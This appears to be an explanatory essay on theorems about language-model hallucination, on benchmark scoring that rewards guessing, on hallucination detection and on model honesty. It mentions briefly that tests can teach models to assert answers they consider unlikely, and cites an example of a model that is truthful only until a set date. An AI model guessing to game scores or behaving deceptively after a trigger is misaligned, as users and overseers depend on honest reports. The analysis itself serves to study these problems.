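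The proof uses an estimate that Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those mentions are of people whose birthdays appear only once. Each of those 20 million mentions gives information found nowhere else in the collection, which suggests that about 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind will belong to people whose birthdays the collection never mentions. If a base model imitates the text faithfully, about 20% of the birthdays it produces will therefore be for such people. It has no basis for choosing among 365 dates, so it will nearly always get these wrong.

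Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability, the error rate is at least

*s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, *E* is the number of wrong answers to each question, *N* is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For the birthdays, *s* is 0.20, *E* is 364 and *N* is 100 million, so the bound is about 0.18 − δ. A well-calibrated base model would get at least about 18% of birthday questions wrong.

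Calibration in the theorem's special sense requires the model to produce its more likely answers about as often as they occur in the training text. A model that says "I don't know" about every birthday it has not seen is well calibrated in the everyday sense, because it never claims more confidence than it should. It is still miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, because documents that mention birthdays rarely say "I don't know". The theorem rules out imitating such text faithfully while avoiding false statements.

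Base models tend to be calibrated in this sense because pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text. Post-training can make them less calibrated. On a multiple-choice test, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training. Post-training also reduced its hallucinations.

The bound does not apply to every kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent books or articles, since most appear in many documents, or to make mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn. The same reasoning should cover most published court decisions. Yet Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations. The theorem gives no reason to think that these errors were unavoidable, and a lawyer can check whether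 a case exists.

*Innovation* (2026) points out another limit of Kalai and Vempala's framework, which defines a fact as any statement that the source documents could contain. If the source is Wikipedia, a statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination even if it is true.

### Why models guess

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. DeepSeek-V3 had been through post-training, so the theorem about base models does not fully explain these errors.

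Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that common tests reward guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, the model scores 70 by admitting ignorance and an average of 76 by guessing. If each wrong answer also loses one point, its average score from guessing falls to 52. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

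They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to score *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) by answering, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows how the best policy changes for a model that is 60% confident. (For a threshold of 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

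| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | say "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | say "I don't know" |

The arithmetic is right, but it does not show how much hallucination comes from these tests. Developers also have a reason to reduce hallucination, since their customers dislike false answers. Only training experiments could measure the effect of changing the scores. Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the related model DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

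### Inevitability in the papers and in the press

Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. The later paper has a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". Even this claim is too strong unless it is limited to calibrated base models, since a base model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors.

News headlines left out such conditions. In 2024 *Scientific American* ran an article titled "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating", and in 2025 *Nature* reported in a headline that hallucinations "can't be stopped" but that some techniques can limit the damage. Suzuki and colleagues also cite a Wikipedia article that presented the diagonal result as a fundamental limitation of language models.

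Researchers have done much the same. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, mentions that Xu and colleagues' theorem concerns a formal world, but treats hallucination as an innate limit on real models and concludes that developers should manage it instead of trying to eliminate it. That advice may be sensible for other reasons. The original papers' titles probably encouraged these readings, since "Hallucination is Inevitable" states no condition and readers can easily forget the condition "calibrated" in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate".

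### Error rates in 2026

Recent measurements suggest that models can keep false answers rare, at least if they often decline to answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the company Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in November 2026. According to Voss, this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

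The number of questions a model declines matters as much as this rate. If a model answers exactly 45% of the questions correctly and the 4.2% is a share of all questions, it declines about 51% of them. If the 4.2% is instead a share of the questions it did not get right, it answers about 2% of all questions wrongly and declines about 53%. In both cases, it avoids errors by leaving about half of the test unanswered. The 4.2% is a measurement of one model on one test, and none of the theorems sets a minimum there, though Voss calls it an "error floor".

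Consistency is a separate problem. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the highest score was 92.4%, so even the best model was not fully reliable on about one easy question in 13. The standard is demanding, because a model that is right 99.9% of the time has about a 10% chance of at least one mistake in 100 attempts. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from the British fact-checking charity's AI benchmark, describes chatbots as having a "confidence problem".

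### Karpowicz's four properties

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, takes a theorem from the economics of auctions and applies it to the inside of a model. The parts of the model are like bidders, each with some knowledge, that compete to influence the answer. An ideal way of combining their knowledge would have four properties:

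- Each part does best by reporting its knowledge truthfully, whatever the other parts report.
- The credits and charges that the parts receive for their influence add up to zero.
- Every part with relevant knowledge benefits from taking part.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Karpowicz proves that no method has all four properties when the parts compete over a relevant fact that all of them hold. The case of two parts, A and B, shows why. Requiring both truthful reporting and the best answer determines the form of the payments. The payments can then add up to zero only if a certain total splits into one amount that depends only on A's report and another that depends only on B's. In a simple case, this total is the value of the best answer. The table assumes that each fact is worth 1.

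| Who reveals a fact | Total if both know the same fact | Total if they know different facts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 1 |
| Only B | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |

A's report and B's each add 1 on their own, so the two together must add 2 for the payments to balance. They do if the facts are different. If both parts contain the same fact, the total is only 1 and the payments cannot balance.

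The easiest property to give up is balance, the requirement that a model's internal credits add up to zero, because no user needs it. Karpowicz proves in the same paper that enforcing this requirement strictly would prevent meaningful reasoning, and calls it the wrong tool for safety. The size of the imbalance also depends on how the model is divided into parts. In Karpowicz's example, a tiny model completes "The quick brown" with "fox", and the imbalance across four parts is 5.563. Counting two of those parts as one reduces it to 3.726 without changing the model's output.

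The impossibility is also easy to avoid in other ways. The proof never uses the third property. If truthful reporting only has to be the best policy on average, rather than regardless of what the other parts report, economists already know how to balance the payments. The conflict also disappears if the model can give a single answer that expresses all of the relevant truth.

Karpowicz acknowledges that the theorem does not prove that any output is false. "Truthful" describes the information passed between parts of the model, not the model's answers to users. The paper also gives an example of a good answer to a question about trade talks, in which the model says that the two countries were negotiating but that it does not know the result. Karpowicz objects that users may find this answer unsatisfying, but that is a minor drawback compared with inventing a trade agreement.

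### When a program can detect hallucinations

If models do make errors, a separate program might catch them. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study whether a detector can learn to tell if a model ever hallucinates. The detector is given a list of possible worlds, each with its own set of correct statements, but is not told which world is real. It receives correct statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if its answer is wrong only finitely many times. Karbasi and colleagues prove that success is impossible for most lists of worlds if the detector receives only correct statements, but possible for every list if it also receives wrong statements labelled as wrong.

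A simple case shows why the labels help. Suppose the statements are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model can produce all of them. Either every number is correct, or only those up to some limit are. After seeing the numbers from 1 to 50, the detector can't tell whether the limit is 50, in which case the model hallucinates, or there is no limit.

If the detector is shown only those 50 numbers, over and over, it must eventually report that the model hallucinates, because the limit may be 50. An opponent can then reveal larger numbers until the detector changes its verdict, as it must if there is no limit, and then repeat the numbers shown so far. This can continue forever, so the detector never settles on a verdict. With labels, the detector can assume there is no limit until it receives a number marked as wrong. If the limit is 50, the number 51 eventually appears with that label, and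 the detector changes its verdict once.

(The paper's own example, in which the correct statements are the multiples of an unknown number, is actually an easy case. The smallest correct statement is the unknown number itself, and the detector will see it sooner or later. The general theorem is unaffected.)

Karbasi and colleagues see their result as support for training with human feedback, which labels bad answers. The result is less informative about how well detectors work in practice, because the theorem requires a verdict on everything a model might ever produce. Even the successful detector has no deadline and cannot determine when its verdict is final. Checking one claim is often much easier. One can look up a citation, or ask the model the same question several times, since invented details tend to vary more than facts do.

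### Whether a model must assert what it does not believe

Kalai and Vempala's theorem comes closest to a result about honesty. They remark that if the training data contain only facts, their bound on false statements is also a bound on how often a model must "lie". A base model that writes down a stranger's birthday has no evidence for the date, but it is doubtful that the model is asserting anything, because it continues documents much as a novelist writes dialogue. The bound also applies only as long as the model keeps imitating its training text, and an assistant that instead says it doesn't know the birthday is not lying.

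Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs. If they don't, honesty in this sense does not apply to them, and no theorem about accuracy could show that they are dishonest. If they do, one rough measure of a model's belief in an answer is the probability that the answer is correct, given the model's internal state. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that internal activity carries information about whether an answer is right. A developer could try to build a model that asserts an answer only when this probability is above 90% and otherwise says it is unsure.

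Such a model would still make mistakes. It might confidently repeat a popular misconception from its training data. It would then be inaccurate but honest, like the doctor who believed in bleeding. The theorem of Xu and colleagues implies that this model is wrong in some possible worlds, but it can be wrong without asserting anything it disbelieves.

A diagonal argument that a model cannot be honest also fails if the model can decline to answer. McCullough's question about the two buttons has no truthful answer for a model that must choose "yes" or "no", but a model that can explain the problem need not assert either.

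The real obstacles to honesty are practical. Tests that reward guessing can teach a model to assert answers it considers unlikely, and researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's beliefs. It is also hard to verify that a model is honest, but Arvan's example of a model that tells the truth only until a certain date depends on the assumption that an honest model could exist, so it does not suggest that honesty is impossible.
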